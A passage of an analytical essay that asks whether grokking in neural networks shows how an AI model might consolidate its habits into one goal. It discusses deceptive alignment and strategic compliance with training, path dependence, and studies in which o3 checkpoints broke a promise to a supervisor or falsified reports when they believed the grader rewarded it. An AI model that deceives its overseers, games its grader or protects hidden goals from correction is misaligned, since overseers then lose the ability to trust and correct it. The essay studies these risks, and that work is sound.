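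Training data don't fully determine the answer to a new sum either. Belrose and Pope consider a network trained on 992 four-digit additions. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training set is 19,999 raised to the power of almost 100 million. Nearly all of them fail on new sums, yet training still produces networks that can add. Similarly, in the coin game, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix the problem. But researchers know the right answer to a sum and can check for it, which they often can't do with goals.

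A better precedent may be a network that moves from one general rule to another. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) discusses networks that learn to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog can bark" into "Can the dog bark?", a network could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In "The dog that can swim will bark", the first, shallow rule moves "can", while the second, grammatical rule moves "will". Some networks start with the shallow rule and later switch, a change that earlier researchers named structural grokking. The improvement appears on sentences unlike those in training. An assistant's habits could likewise give way to a single aim with no visible change in familiar settings. The researchers who studied questions knew which sentences would separate the two rules, but testers of an assistant would first have to guess which aims it might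 have.

It is also unclear whether a single objective could fit the data equally well. An assistant that only wanted to help people would lose reward whenever raters preferred flattery. An assistant that wanted high scores would avoid this problem if it could tell what each grader rewards. A very capable system could also earn high reward with almost any aim by behaving well in training for strategic reasons.

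Even that might not work perfectly. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Fred loves the work for its own sake, while Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would distract him and make him gentler with the animals. Carlsmith notes that many people work well for purely instrumental reasons, so the example doesn't refute the second premise. But if a single aim reduced performance even slightly, training would push against it.

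### One circuit or many?

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the same few frequencies to compute every sum, so training on one pair strengthened weights that other pairs used too. A disposition may not depend on a single shared mechanism. The assistant's flattery might involve one circuit that detects what a user hopes to hear, another that softens criticism and another that picks compliments, each active in different conversations. Carlsmith thinks much human behaviour works this way. People grab a cookie as they pass the jar without having decided to, and traders and therapists rely heavily on gut instinct. If an assistant works similarly, giving it a new aim could mean changing its patterns of attention, its tastes and its rules of thumb, and these changes need not happen together.

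Consolidation might instead leave all the habits in place and add one circuit that determines when each operates. *Value systematization* allows for something like this, since an agent might keep most of its goals and change only which are ends and which are means. The change would be local and perhaps quick, but it would save nothing. If three habits require 40 units each and the new circuit requires 20, the total rises from 120 units to 140. Training would have to favour the new circuit for some other reason, most obviously because it led to more reward, and developers might notice that increase.

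### Is one objective cheaper?

Varma and colleagues could measure how large a network's weights had to be to memorise the answers or to apply the rule. The equivalent requirement for a goal is harder to define. Ngo argues that it depends on the concepts a system already uses to predict the world, since it would be strange to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. Similarly, "get a high score from the grader" is an easy goal to acquire only for a network that already represents graders.

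Ngo doubts that simpler values would make the whole network simpler, and this doubt applies to the assistant too. The habit of writing code that passes tests leads almost directly to an action, but an assistant that wants high scores has to work out who is grading, what they reward and whether they will check.

Ngo responds to the related worry that broad values take too long to apply. An agent with broad values can work out good policies once and then follow them by default, as utilitarians usually do, while an agent with many narrow values loses time whenever those values conflict. But the stored policies take up space in the network, which offsets some of the space saved by not learning separate habits.

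Whether merging separate habits into a shared aim is worthwhile probably depends on how many settings the training covers. Suppose each habit requires 10 units, while a shared aim requires 60 plus 2 for each setting where it applies. With three settings, the habits require 30 units and the shared aim requires 66. The shared aim first requires less at eight settings, with 76 units against 80. Carlsmith expects a similar trade-off between flexibility and speed. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency. People also systematize selectively. Ngo observes that they feel a strong urge to systematize their morality but rarely their taste in food.

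Pressure towards simplicity can even make a goal narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. In his example, an AI that values acquiring resources goes through further training in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns just as much reward, and if that value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. An assistant that wanted high scores from any grader might end up wanting only to pass tests if its developers trained it long enough on programming alone. This resembles ungrokking, in which networks lost the general solution after further training on a small part of the addition table.

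Concretization can also follow systematization. If an agent merges nine of its ten values into one, the tenth makes up a much larger share of the remaining complexity, so training may discard it. Ngo thinks concretization might also work against deceptive alignment. A hidden aim that rarely affects what a system does adds complexity without adding reward, and it might be simpler for the system to actually want what it had pretended to want.

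A commenter on Ngo's post suggests another way to simplify. An agent can drop a value that its other values always outweigh, and its actions will stay the same. Training could therefore shorten a list of dispositions without merging them. The third premise holds only if merging the dispositions gives a simpler result than keeping them separate or simplifying them in these other ways.

### Does half a goal earn anything?

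Gradient descent follows changes that help immediately. A weak addition circuit helps because weight decay can then shrink the stored answers a little. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, Carlsmith asks whether the same could be true of a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period whose results training takes into account. He considers a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that any tiny adjustment to the man's synapses would make him care mostly about the distant future.

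Some sceptics of deceptive alignment have turned this doubt into an argument about gradients. To behave well now for the sake of a different aim later, a system needs an aim that lasts until developers stop correcting it and an understanding that it is in training. Neither produces this behaviour without the other, so at the start, a little more of either brings no benefit. Even if the system understands its situation, an aim that extends slightly past the episode isn't enough, because the correction will go on for much longer. Such an aim is likely to reduce reward, since the system will spend effort on results that training doesn't count.

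The argument about needing two things at once would also imply that the circuit in the earlier example could not grow. That circuit's strength was the product of two weights, each useless without the other, yet it still grew. It would have been stuck only if both weights had started at exactly zero.

The need for a long enough horizon is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each extra day of foresight lowers reward by 0.01 units, and that a system with more than 100 days strategically complies with training, which earns it 5 units. A system with 101 days of foresight earns about 4 units more than a system with none. But each of the first 100 days lowers reward, so gradient descent would not lengthen the horizon from zero.

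There may be ways round this. Carlsmith points out that goals don't necessarily have time limits. A system that gets five minutes to solve a maths problem might still care whether the problem is solved afterwards. Its foresight would then be long from the beginning and wouldn't need to grow day by day. Training would discourage this only when it reduced reward, for example if the system spent its five minutes writing a public appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century. Carlsmith also warns that intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable when a network has so many weights to adjust, and compares them to the mistaken intuition that eyes could not have evolved.

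Orthonormal suggests another possible route, in which a planner could take over piece by piece. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* illustrates this with an imaginary network that predicts the night sky as seen from ten thousand star systems. The network first memorises the path of every planet. Later it replaces the memorised shapes with epicycles, an old geometrical model of planetary motion, and then with Kepler's laws. Each replacement makes the network simpler, so it doesn't have to reach the final theory in one step.

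This is a reasonable explanation of how a planner could come to handle more situations, but not of how it would come to look further ahead. The assistant's habits could merge into an aim of scoring well on the current task, with some gain at each step, without that aim extending beyond the episode. The argument about gradients is therefore a fairly good objection to long-term scheming developing gradually, but a much weaker objection to consolidation itself.

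### Training that keeps changing

Power and colleagues trained their networks on a fixed table, so a network's answer to 3 + 6 had no effect on which sum came next. An assistant would more plausibly acquire goals during reinforcement learning, in which it makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Its training data consist of these attempts, so they change as its behavior changes. For example, an assistant that flatters people will have many conversations in which flattery earns reward. Developers may also change the reward. An assistant might therefore never go through the long period, seen in grokking, when a network has fitted its data but continues to train on the same examples.

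Plateaus in reinforcement learning can have a different cause from those in modular addition. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 4 billion weights to solve puzzles by writing programs in an invented language. Before this training, the model failed every test puzzle even with 128 attempts at each. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so if they all fail, it has nothing to reinforce. The team first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model began to improve but soon stalled, with almost no programs passing every test. The team then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100%.

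Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the model was still failing its training problems during the plateau. The change was abrupt, but there was no delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains when such plateaus should arise. It analyses a simplified transformer that already knows how to perform each step of a problem but must learn to chain the steps together, and is rewarded only for the final answer. If the training problems gradually increase in length, the shorter ones keep providing a useful signal until slightly longer ones become learnable, and progress is steady. If the lengths jump, say from 10 steps to 200, the network goes through a long plateau and then improves suddenly. Similarly, in experiments with multiplication, training on a smooth range of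 digit lengths produced steady progress, while large gaps left the harder problems unsolved for long periods, sometimes until a late, sudden improvement.

By analogy, an assistant trained in many overlapping settings might extend its aims gradually, and large gaps between settings might produce jumps. But both papers are about skills that increase the reward. If habits merged without changing the reward, developers would see no jump in it.

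A network could also keep old behaviours when its training changes. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, study primacy bias, in which early training data make a network generalise worse on later tasks. They propose that a network overwrites outdated features by the same process that replaces memorising features during grokking. This process depends on the effective learning rate, which is the size of the updates relative to the weights. In networks whose output stays the same when all the weights grow by the same factor, doubling the parameter norm cuts this rate to a quarter under plain gradient descent and to half under common adaptive methods.

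Lyle and colleagues could trigger grokking at any point in training on addition modulo 117 by raising the effective learning rate again. The same technique improved results in reinforcement learning. An assistant's early dispositions might therefore persist until a new stage of training raises the rate. If so, the timing of consolidation would depend heavily on the developers' training schedule.

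### Can a goal snap into place at all?

All of this assumes that a network can acquire a goal, which Belrose and Pope deny in the sense that matters here. In their reductionist view, a network learns heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. They say much the same about a frog that snaps at flies. Small black dots in its natural surroundings are usually flies, and Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact about whether the frog is after flies or small black dots.

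They also make an engineering argument that a system able to pursue any goal its designers inserted would have to retain a lot of information that is useless for its current task, so a specialised system is usually more efficient. Even a component that looks like a goal may not function as one. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that, given enough proposals, the system would pick plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery, rather than resort to blackmail to prevent lawsuits.

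Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, it would be very hard to verify that a network has consolidated a goal, but goals could still have a basis inside the network.

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, critics replied that people seem to have internal goals, and that some change to a person's brain could make them coherently pursue different ones. Another commenter asked whether Belrose and Pope expected AI systems not to learn goal-directed reasoning even when developers train them directly on tasks that require it. Training a whole network at once doesn't rule out separate parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they still ended up highly modular. A reductionist can also identify goals with mechanisms inside the network instead of patterns of behaviour.

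The hospital planner example is a good reason not to assume that one component contains a system's goal. It is less useful for predicting how trained agents behave, because the planner's classifier never learns from the results of its choices. A network trained on the outcomes of operations would lose reward if it never allowed an operation.

Carlsmith treats the separation between a system's goals and the rest of the system as a matter of degree. In a system with clean goal-directedness, one part represents the goal and the rest works out how to achieve it, so changing that one part redirects everything else. With messy goal-directedness, purposeful behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to separate the system's goals from its beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle, since they can plan for new tasks but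 also do a great deal on autopilot. He thinks even somewhat superhuman AI may stay partly messy, and notes that messy agents can still seek power, as humans do.

Consolidation could be fast in a clean system, because a small change to the part that represents the goal could alter the assistant's behaviour in many unfamiliar situations at once. The network would first need a planner that could take on the new goal. In a messy system, a new aim would probably spread unevenly. The assistant might pursue high scores in programming while still flattering users out of habit, and its performance could suffer while the aim spread. For a reductionist like Belrose or Pope, consolidation could only mean that one short description had come to predict the assistant's behaviour better than three separate ones, which could happen at any speed. On this view, there might be hidden progress in the circuits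 that produce the behaviour, but there would be no separate fact about a goal forming.

An AI with conflicting impulses might also settle quickly on one coherent objective by reflecting on what it wants. Carlsmith describes accounts in which this happens, somewhat as some people adopt very long-term goals after studying ethics. The change could occur within a single chain of reasoning, without the slow circuit growth that makes grokking a useful comparison. Carlsmith doubts that the human example is strong evidence about AI. Many people aren't inclined to reflect like this and do difficult work without it, and those who do reflect often still choose short-term goals.

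Researchers could test whether an assistant is closer to the clean or the messy case by editing its network until it stopped pursuing high scores in programming, then checking whether it still flattered users. The edit would have to leave its ability to plan intact, because habits with separate aims might still share a planner. If the flattery stopped too, the two habits would probably share an aim. This wouldn't settle whether goals are real, since a reductionist could accept that the habits share a circuit without calling that circuit a goal.

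## Does grokking show that training settles on one fixed goal?

Networks that grok end up with an exact algorithm. Some writers have drawn conclusions about goals from this result, regardless of when or how quickly the networks reach it. One is that training leads to much the same result whatever path it takes. Another is that gradient descent can move from one solution to a better one far away, so a system's early goals may not last.

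Both conclusions concern path dependence, which is how much the final network depends on details of the training run, such as the order in which it learned things. Suppose developers train two assistants on the same data, but one learns to please users before it learns what a grader is, and the other learns these in the opposite order. The two assistants could end up with different goals if path dependence is high, but they should end up much the same if it is low.

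### Hubinger's argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger uses grokking as evidence for low path dependence. The network spends a long time learning what he calls "a bunch of random stuff" and then arrives at the exact algorithm, so the early period apparently made no difference. He also cites evidence against low path dependence. Researchers who fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, several times on the same data sometimes got versions that generalised in completely different ways, and reinforcement learning runs with identical set-ups can succeed or fail by chance. Hubinger leaned only slightly towards low path dependence and thought the truth could lie in between.

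In a footnote to the talk, a listener objected that they had heard grokking stops when researchers turn off weight decay. Hubinger agreed and took this as a sign that training has a built-in preference for simple solutions. When pressed, he suggested that without weight decay there might just be too little gradient left to change anything. Prieto and colleagues later supported this guess when they traced such failures to rounding errors that wipe out the gradient.

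Hubinger mainly asks which of three kinds of system training would produce. The first has the goals its developers intended. The second has the goal of finding out what they intend and doing it. The third is deceptive and behaves well so that it can pursue some other aim later. He assumes all three understand the developers' wishes and behave identically in training.

If path dependence is low, Hubinger expects the result to depend mostly on simplicity. All three systems need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how much it takes to specify their objectives. For illustration, suppose the developers' full objective takes 200 units to specify, a reliable pointer to it takes 50, and an arbitrary long-term aim takes 5. If the developers' objective were more complicated, it would take more units to specify, and the pointer probably would too, but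 the arbitrary aim would still take 5. The deceptive system also has to work out that behaving well serves its aim, which makes it slower. Hubinger doubts that this would protect developers, because the fastest or smallest model that fits the data tends to generalise badly.

If path dependence is high, the order of learning matters more. Hubinger expects a system to pick up rough substitutes for the intended goal early, and to understand its training before those substitutes are accurate. Turning the substitutes into long-term goals would then improve its performance immediately, because the system would use everything it knew about the developers' wishes to get through training.

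He therefore expects deception whether path dependence is high or low, and grokking matters more to the choice of remedy than to his conclusion. If path dependence is high, developers could inspect a system's early substitutes and correct them before it had any reason to hide them, but if it is low, later training might undo the correction.

### How similar are networks that have grokked?

Hubinger's reading has some support. Almost none of the functions that fit a set of training sums also get other sums right, yet training still produces one that does. This is good evidence that training can strongly favour a compact rule over the alternatives, but much weaker evidence about what happens when several solutions are equally good.

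Which frequencies a network uses depends on its random starting weights. But in the network that He and colleagues studied, which had 512 neurons and only 11 possible frequencies, every frequency ended up with some neurons. The starting weights determined what each neuron did but had much less influence on the network as a whole.

Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used the Clock, the algorithm that adds angles. Others used the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. On an ordinary clock face, the centre is halfway between 1 and 7 and also halfway between 2 and 8, so the Pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 using that circle alone.

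In general, the Pizza's score for the right answer is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

Three sums that equal 2 modulo 7 show the effect:

| Sum | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 | Pizza total | Clock total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.52 | 2.00 |
| 3 + 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 2.00 |
| 0 + 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 2.00 |

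Each frequency is weak on different sums, so combining several makes up for the weaknesses of each. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one frequency's circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and with six it got all of them. A Clock network got every sum right with only three.

Which of the two procedures a network used depended mainly on its architecture. Networks with weak attention tended to use the Pizza and those with strong attention the Clock, though wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the Clock. Both descriptions first require the embedding to form clean circles, and many networks did not meet this requirement. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the team's strict standard for it, as did between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers.

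*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that these differences are mostly superficial, because both procedures use frequencies to narrow down the answer in the same way. In many networks with up to four layers, replacing the neurons' activity with fitted waves left accuracy intact.

The paper also explains why it matters so little which frequencies a network ends up with, by proving that a small random set is usually enough. For addition modulo 113, its formula implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer, which scores 6, beats every wrong one by more than 0.6. For a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies are enough.

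Whether two networks have learned the same solution therefore depends on how abstractly we describe them. Researchers have disagreed about this on other tasks too. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of adding angles to a broader family of operations, including rearranging lists. A later team studied networks trained on list rearrangement under the same conditions and described a different mechanism.

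### Why the differences would matter for goals

In modular addition, researchers can test every input a network could receive, because it has no symbol for any number outside the table. Two networks that get every input right give the same answers, however different they are inside, so none of this variation can lead to unexpected answers.

The situations an assistant might face can't all be listed. Suppose three training runs produce one assistant that wants high scores, one that wants human approval, and one that wants to stay deployed. All three might behave the same way throughout training. They even share an abstract procedure of working out what the evaluator rewards and then doing it. But they would behave differently if the grader were a program that no human checked, or if the developers announced that they were about to retire the assistant.

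The kind of low path dependence that matters for safety is that separate runs behave alike in situations outside their training. Arithmetic experiments can show this only for tasks where one compact rule covers every case, so the result may not carry over to goals. If several goals are about equally simple and earn equal reward, the goal a network learns is better compared to the frequencies that networks use for arithmetic, which vary from run to run.

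A training process with low path dependence gives consistent results, but it could reliably produce the same wrong goal. Hubinger describes training a network to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network always sorts by colour, although sorting by shape would have fitted the training data just as well.

### Could later training replace an agent's goals?

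In *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* (2025), Mikhail Samin uses grokking to argue that a capable system's goals could keep changing. He starts from the claim that a sufficiently capable system that knows it is in training will seek maximum reward whatever it ultimately wants, because otherwise training would alter it. A system that wants paperclips and one that wants something kinder would then earn the same reward. Training could improve their abilities but would not favour either goal, so the final goal would be effectively random, perhaps with some bias towards goals that are short to describe.

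Samin uses grokking to argue that a system might not keep decent goals it acquired before becoming this capable. If the network could implement a better agent with a somewhat different design, gradient descent might reach that design even from far away. The new agent might reuse some of the old agent's machinery, but it would store its goals elsewhere and in another form. Such replacements could happen many times. On this view, even a system that was already complying with training to protect its goals might fail, because a different agent could earn more reward.

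Samin's evidence is that, in the network Nanda and colleagues analysed, the general solution was visible to gradient descent "from the start of the training" and grew alongside the memorised answers. This is partly right, because the general circuit did grow for thousands of epochs before held-out accuracy jumped. But Nanda and colleagues report that the network did not use the frequencies of its final algorithm during memorisation, which took the first 1,400 epochs, or about 15% of the time before the jump. This finding doesn't support Samin's claim, but it doesn't rule it out, because a very weak circuit might have existed without a measurable effect.

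He and colleagues offer better support. In their network, all the frequencies in a neuron grew during memorisation, at different rates, and the later algorithm was built from the strongest ones. But when memorisation ended, the only held-out sums the network got right were training examples with the numbers swapped, such as 6 + 3 when it had trained on 3 + 6. The early growth produced components that both solutions could use, but not yet a faint copy of the finished algorithm.

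The claim that gradient descent can detect a distant solution also needs qualification. Training could reach a better agent only if the agent's unfinished parts were already useful, as those of the addition circuit were. Most of Hampton and colleagues' one-layer networks never reached the general solution, although it was available to them in principle. Samin acknowledges that it is unclear how far the lesson from grokking extends.

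Even if a better agent did take over, it wouldn't necessarily have new goals. In grokking, the old solution disappears because it does the same job as the new one less efficiently. A better planner could replace the old one and still serve the old goal, provided that the network represents the goal separately from the planner. Samin's argument is more convincing if the original goal existed only in the way many components worked together, because improving some components and discarding others could then destroy it.

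### Would goals freeze once a system plays along?

The crystallization hypothesis holds that once a system starts complying with training to protect its goals, those goals stop changing. This is almost the opposite of Samin's view. Hubinger describes something like this hypothesis in his account of high path dependence. The system already does whatever earns the most reward, so changing its ultimate goals would bring no improvement, and only regularisation would still act on them.

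Samin and Hubinger start from the same premise, that a goal's content no longer affects reward, but disagree about the result. The premise alone doesn't favour crystallization. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that if many goals would lead a system to cooperate with training, training could move it from one of those goals to another. A system that wanted to escape and make paperclips might become one that wanted to escape and make staples, without losing reward at any point.

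In modular addition, the choice of frequencies makes almost no difference to how well a finished network performs. Chance fixes them early, and they tend to stay because removing any key frequency raises the loss, so the network can't easily drift from one to another. An arbitrary goal could also be stable, but that depends on whether shifting gradually to another goal would raise the loss. A system that cared about both paperclips and staples would presumably comply with training just as well as one that cared about only one of them, so there may be no loss barrier between the two goals.

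Carlsmith also doubts that training can improve a system's abilities without affecting its goals. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts their brain to reinforce good stacking. If crystallization is right, the machine will improve the altruist's skill without changing their values, as long as they stack as well as they can. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would more likely come to love well-stacked bricks and feel revulsion at badly stacked ones. In a messy system, where goals are mixed up with habits and tastes, the adjustments that improve skill would also change goals.

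Playing along also takes extra work, because the system has to think about its training, decide to cooperate and keep checking whether it is time to stop. If a system that simply wanted to do the task could skip this work and earn slightly more reward, training could still change the goal.

In a looser version of the hypothesis, playing along with training only slows the change in goals. A system that wants paperclips might end up wanting blue paperclips. Judged by its original goal, this wastes resources on paint but is far better than losing interest in paperclips altogether. Carlsmith finds it harder to say how large the changes would be. He suspects that if training pushes hard for every bit of reward, goals that keep changing would end up in whatever form earns the most, such as an obsession with bricks. With less pressure, much of the original goal could survive.

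A system that knew training would replace its goal anyway would have less reason to cooperate. But the system that replaced it would face the same choice and might reason in the same way. Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this, though he guesses that a system that wanted paperclips and foresaw that training would make it want staples instead wouldn't cooperate.

Grokking fits poorly with crystallization, the idea that a system's goals stop changing once it starts to comply strategically with training. Under crystallization, the final goal depends on which goal the system had at that moment, which is high path dependence. Hubinger uses grokking as evidence for low path dependence. Anyone who thinks networks generally replace their early solutions, as they do in grokking, should be less confident that an early goal would last.

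### Could a consolidated goal come apart?

A network can lose the general solution after finding it. In ungrokking, further training on a small part of the addition table brings back memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* also reports that networks sometimes went through sudden changes beyond the usual three phases, so an exact algorithm is not necessarily the last thing a network learns.

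The equivalent for an assistant would be a single aim breaking up into habits again. In the earlier example, each habit needs 10 units, and a shared aim needs 60 plus 2 for each setting. Over ten settings, the shared aim needs 80 units and the habits need 100. If developers then trained the assistant in only three of those settings, the shared aim would need 66 units and three habits only 30. Pressure towards solutions that need fewer units would now favour the habits. The assistant could keep performing perfectly in those three settings while losing the aim that had guided it everywhere else. This could happen as easily to an aim that developers had worked hard to instil as to a dangerous one.

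Playing along with training would not protect the goal, because the habits would earn full reward too. The system would need a way to perform worse if its goal changed. For example, it could check whether it still wanted paperclips and deliberately do badly if it didn't. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any system that wasn't wildly superhuman, partly because the check would have to react to tiny changes in the goal, and partly because training might remove the check.

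The ungrokking experiments suggest that a general solution is easier to keep than to find. In Varma and colleagues' tests, networks that had grokked needed about half as many pairs as networks trained from scratch to reach similar accuracy. Two networks training on the same pairs could therefore behave very differently if one had previously trained on the whole table. This is an example of path dependence, although Hubinger used the same task as evidence against it.

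Researchers could look for the same effect in assistants by training one in many settings and then in only a few, and training another in those few from the start. They could then compare the two in unfamiliar situations. If the first still acted on a broad aim after long training in the few settings, and the second never developed one, the order of training would have caused the difference.

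## Do dispositions in trained models appear abruptly?

In grokking-like consolidation, a single objective would build up while behaviour stayed the same, then take over quickly. Researchers haven't looked for this directly, but they have tracked simpler things during training, including how strongly a model sides with its grader, how easily a wrong hint sways it, when a narrow bad habit spreads, and when an agent starts to plan. Several of the studies compare only a few checkpoints, or only a model before and after training, so they show more about how far a disposition spread than how fast.

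### Reward-seeking during one run of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) is the most relevant study. It looks for the running example's aim of getting a high score from whatever is doing the grading. It compared four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training.

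They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because doing what the grader rewards and following the developers' intentions usually lead to the same behaviour. The team therefore changed the model's beliefs by training one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides, in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the two swapped. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks much more often than the second, the checkpoint tends to do what it believes the grader rewards rather than what it believes the leadership prefers.

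The documents had to describe two authorities that disagreed, because models otherwise assumed that everyone agreed. In an early trial, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

The team trained 36 copies of each of the four checkpoints, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law. The pull towards the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The pull between any two of the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities.

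An honesty test measures the size of the change better, although the team ran it on only two checkpoints. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
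|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high under the first belief, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

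Before this extra training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did after training on documents in which the grader rewards completion. Nearly all of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. A simple explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed graders want finished work.

The rise was pronounced and nearly monotonic on two of the four main coding tests. On the other two it was smaller, and for some pairings of authorities the change was uncertain or slightly negative. This looks more like steady growth than a jump, but four checkpoints leave only three intervals, and a fast change could have happened within any of them. The study also can't establish whether the rise was delayed, because that would require knowing when o3 had mastered its training tasks.

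The comparison of two o3 checkpoints comes closer to showing hidden progress. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the checkpoints mentioned the grader at similar rates (30 to 32% of transcripts) and took actions aimed at it at similar rates (39 to 42%). A reader of those transcripts would probably have missed how much more the late checkpoint's honesty depended on the grader. But there were signs of change elsewhere. According to Højmark and colleagues, earlier work found that metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, increased over the same run.

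Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, as Claude Fable 5 trained, its internal activity increasingly distinguished environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones, and it did more unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and training reward fell. This is a kind of hidden progress, but training could strengthen the representation directly because it helped the model earn reward. The argument for consolidation needs an example of an aim that forms while performance stays level.

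It is unclear whether this is one disposition or an objective. The late checkpoint followed the grader on quotation marks, other points of style and whether to keep a promise, so its behavior was broader than a habit of passing tests. But most of the evaluations involved short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, so the same model might rely on other habits in conversation. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim.

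The result comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a poor set-up could cause a negative result on a new model.

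### How a habit spreads through selection

Reinforcement learning can also make a disposition appear suddenly without building anything new, simply by making some of a model's existing responses more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how much the average level of a trait, *T*, changes in one training update:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

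Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes from one generation to the next. Here *s* is a response's score for the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which the update multiplies that response's probability. The first term, selection, is the covariance between *s* and *ω*, which is positive when responses with the trait gain probability. The second term, transmission, is the average change in the score of the same response, weighted by *ω*. This term is zero for outward behaviour, because a flattering reply, for example, is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it.

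If every response either has the trait or lacks it, the selection term becomes *T*(1 − *T*)*d*, where *d* is the average *ω* of responses with the trait minus the average of those without. Suppose *d* stays at 0.2 throughout training:

| Responses with the trait | Change after one update |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 points |
| 1% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 5 points |
| 90% | 1.8 points |

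The trait takes about 26 updates to climb from 0.1% to 10% and about 22 more to reach 90%. For the first dozen updates, a tester who sampled 100 responses at a time would usually find one case or none. The tester's curve would look flat and then steep, even though a large enough sample would have shown the trait growing throughout. An apparent jump in a disposition is therefore not evidence that a hidden circuit was forming.

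Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy in a model with 0.5 billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and earned reward only for correct answers. The hints were right between 10 and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Training lasted 100 updates, and every five updates the team used 512 questions with wrong hints to measure how far the hints pulled the model's answers. The sum of the equation's estimates for the individual updates closely matched the measured change.

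The sampling is unusually fine, but the match doesn't show that the change was gradual, because the equation would also hold for a sudden jump. The match is better evidence of where the behaviour came from. The team estimated each change from answers the model gave before the update, so the sycophancy must have grown largely out of answers it already produced. In a simulation with a fixed list of possible actions, a trait that none of the actions displayed could not spread, however strongly it correlated with reward. The language model experiment covers only one disposition in one kind of problem, and doesn't test whether several habits came to serve the same aim.

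Consolidation resembling grokking would appear in the transmission term. If the assistant's aim changed while its answers stayed the same, there would be almost no selection to measure. A measure of the aim inside the network could still change, because the network would be processing the same answers differently. Soubki and colleagues tracked some internal features, but their experiment could not have detected this hidden progress because they trained only the layers above the one they measured, which held transmission at zero.

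### Does varied training favour one aim?

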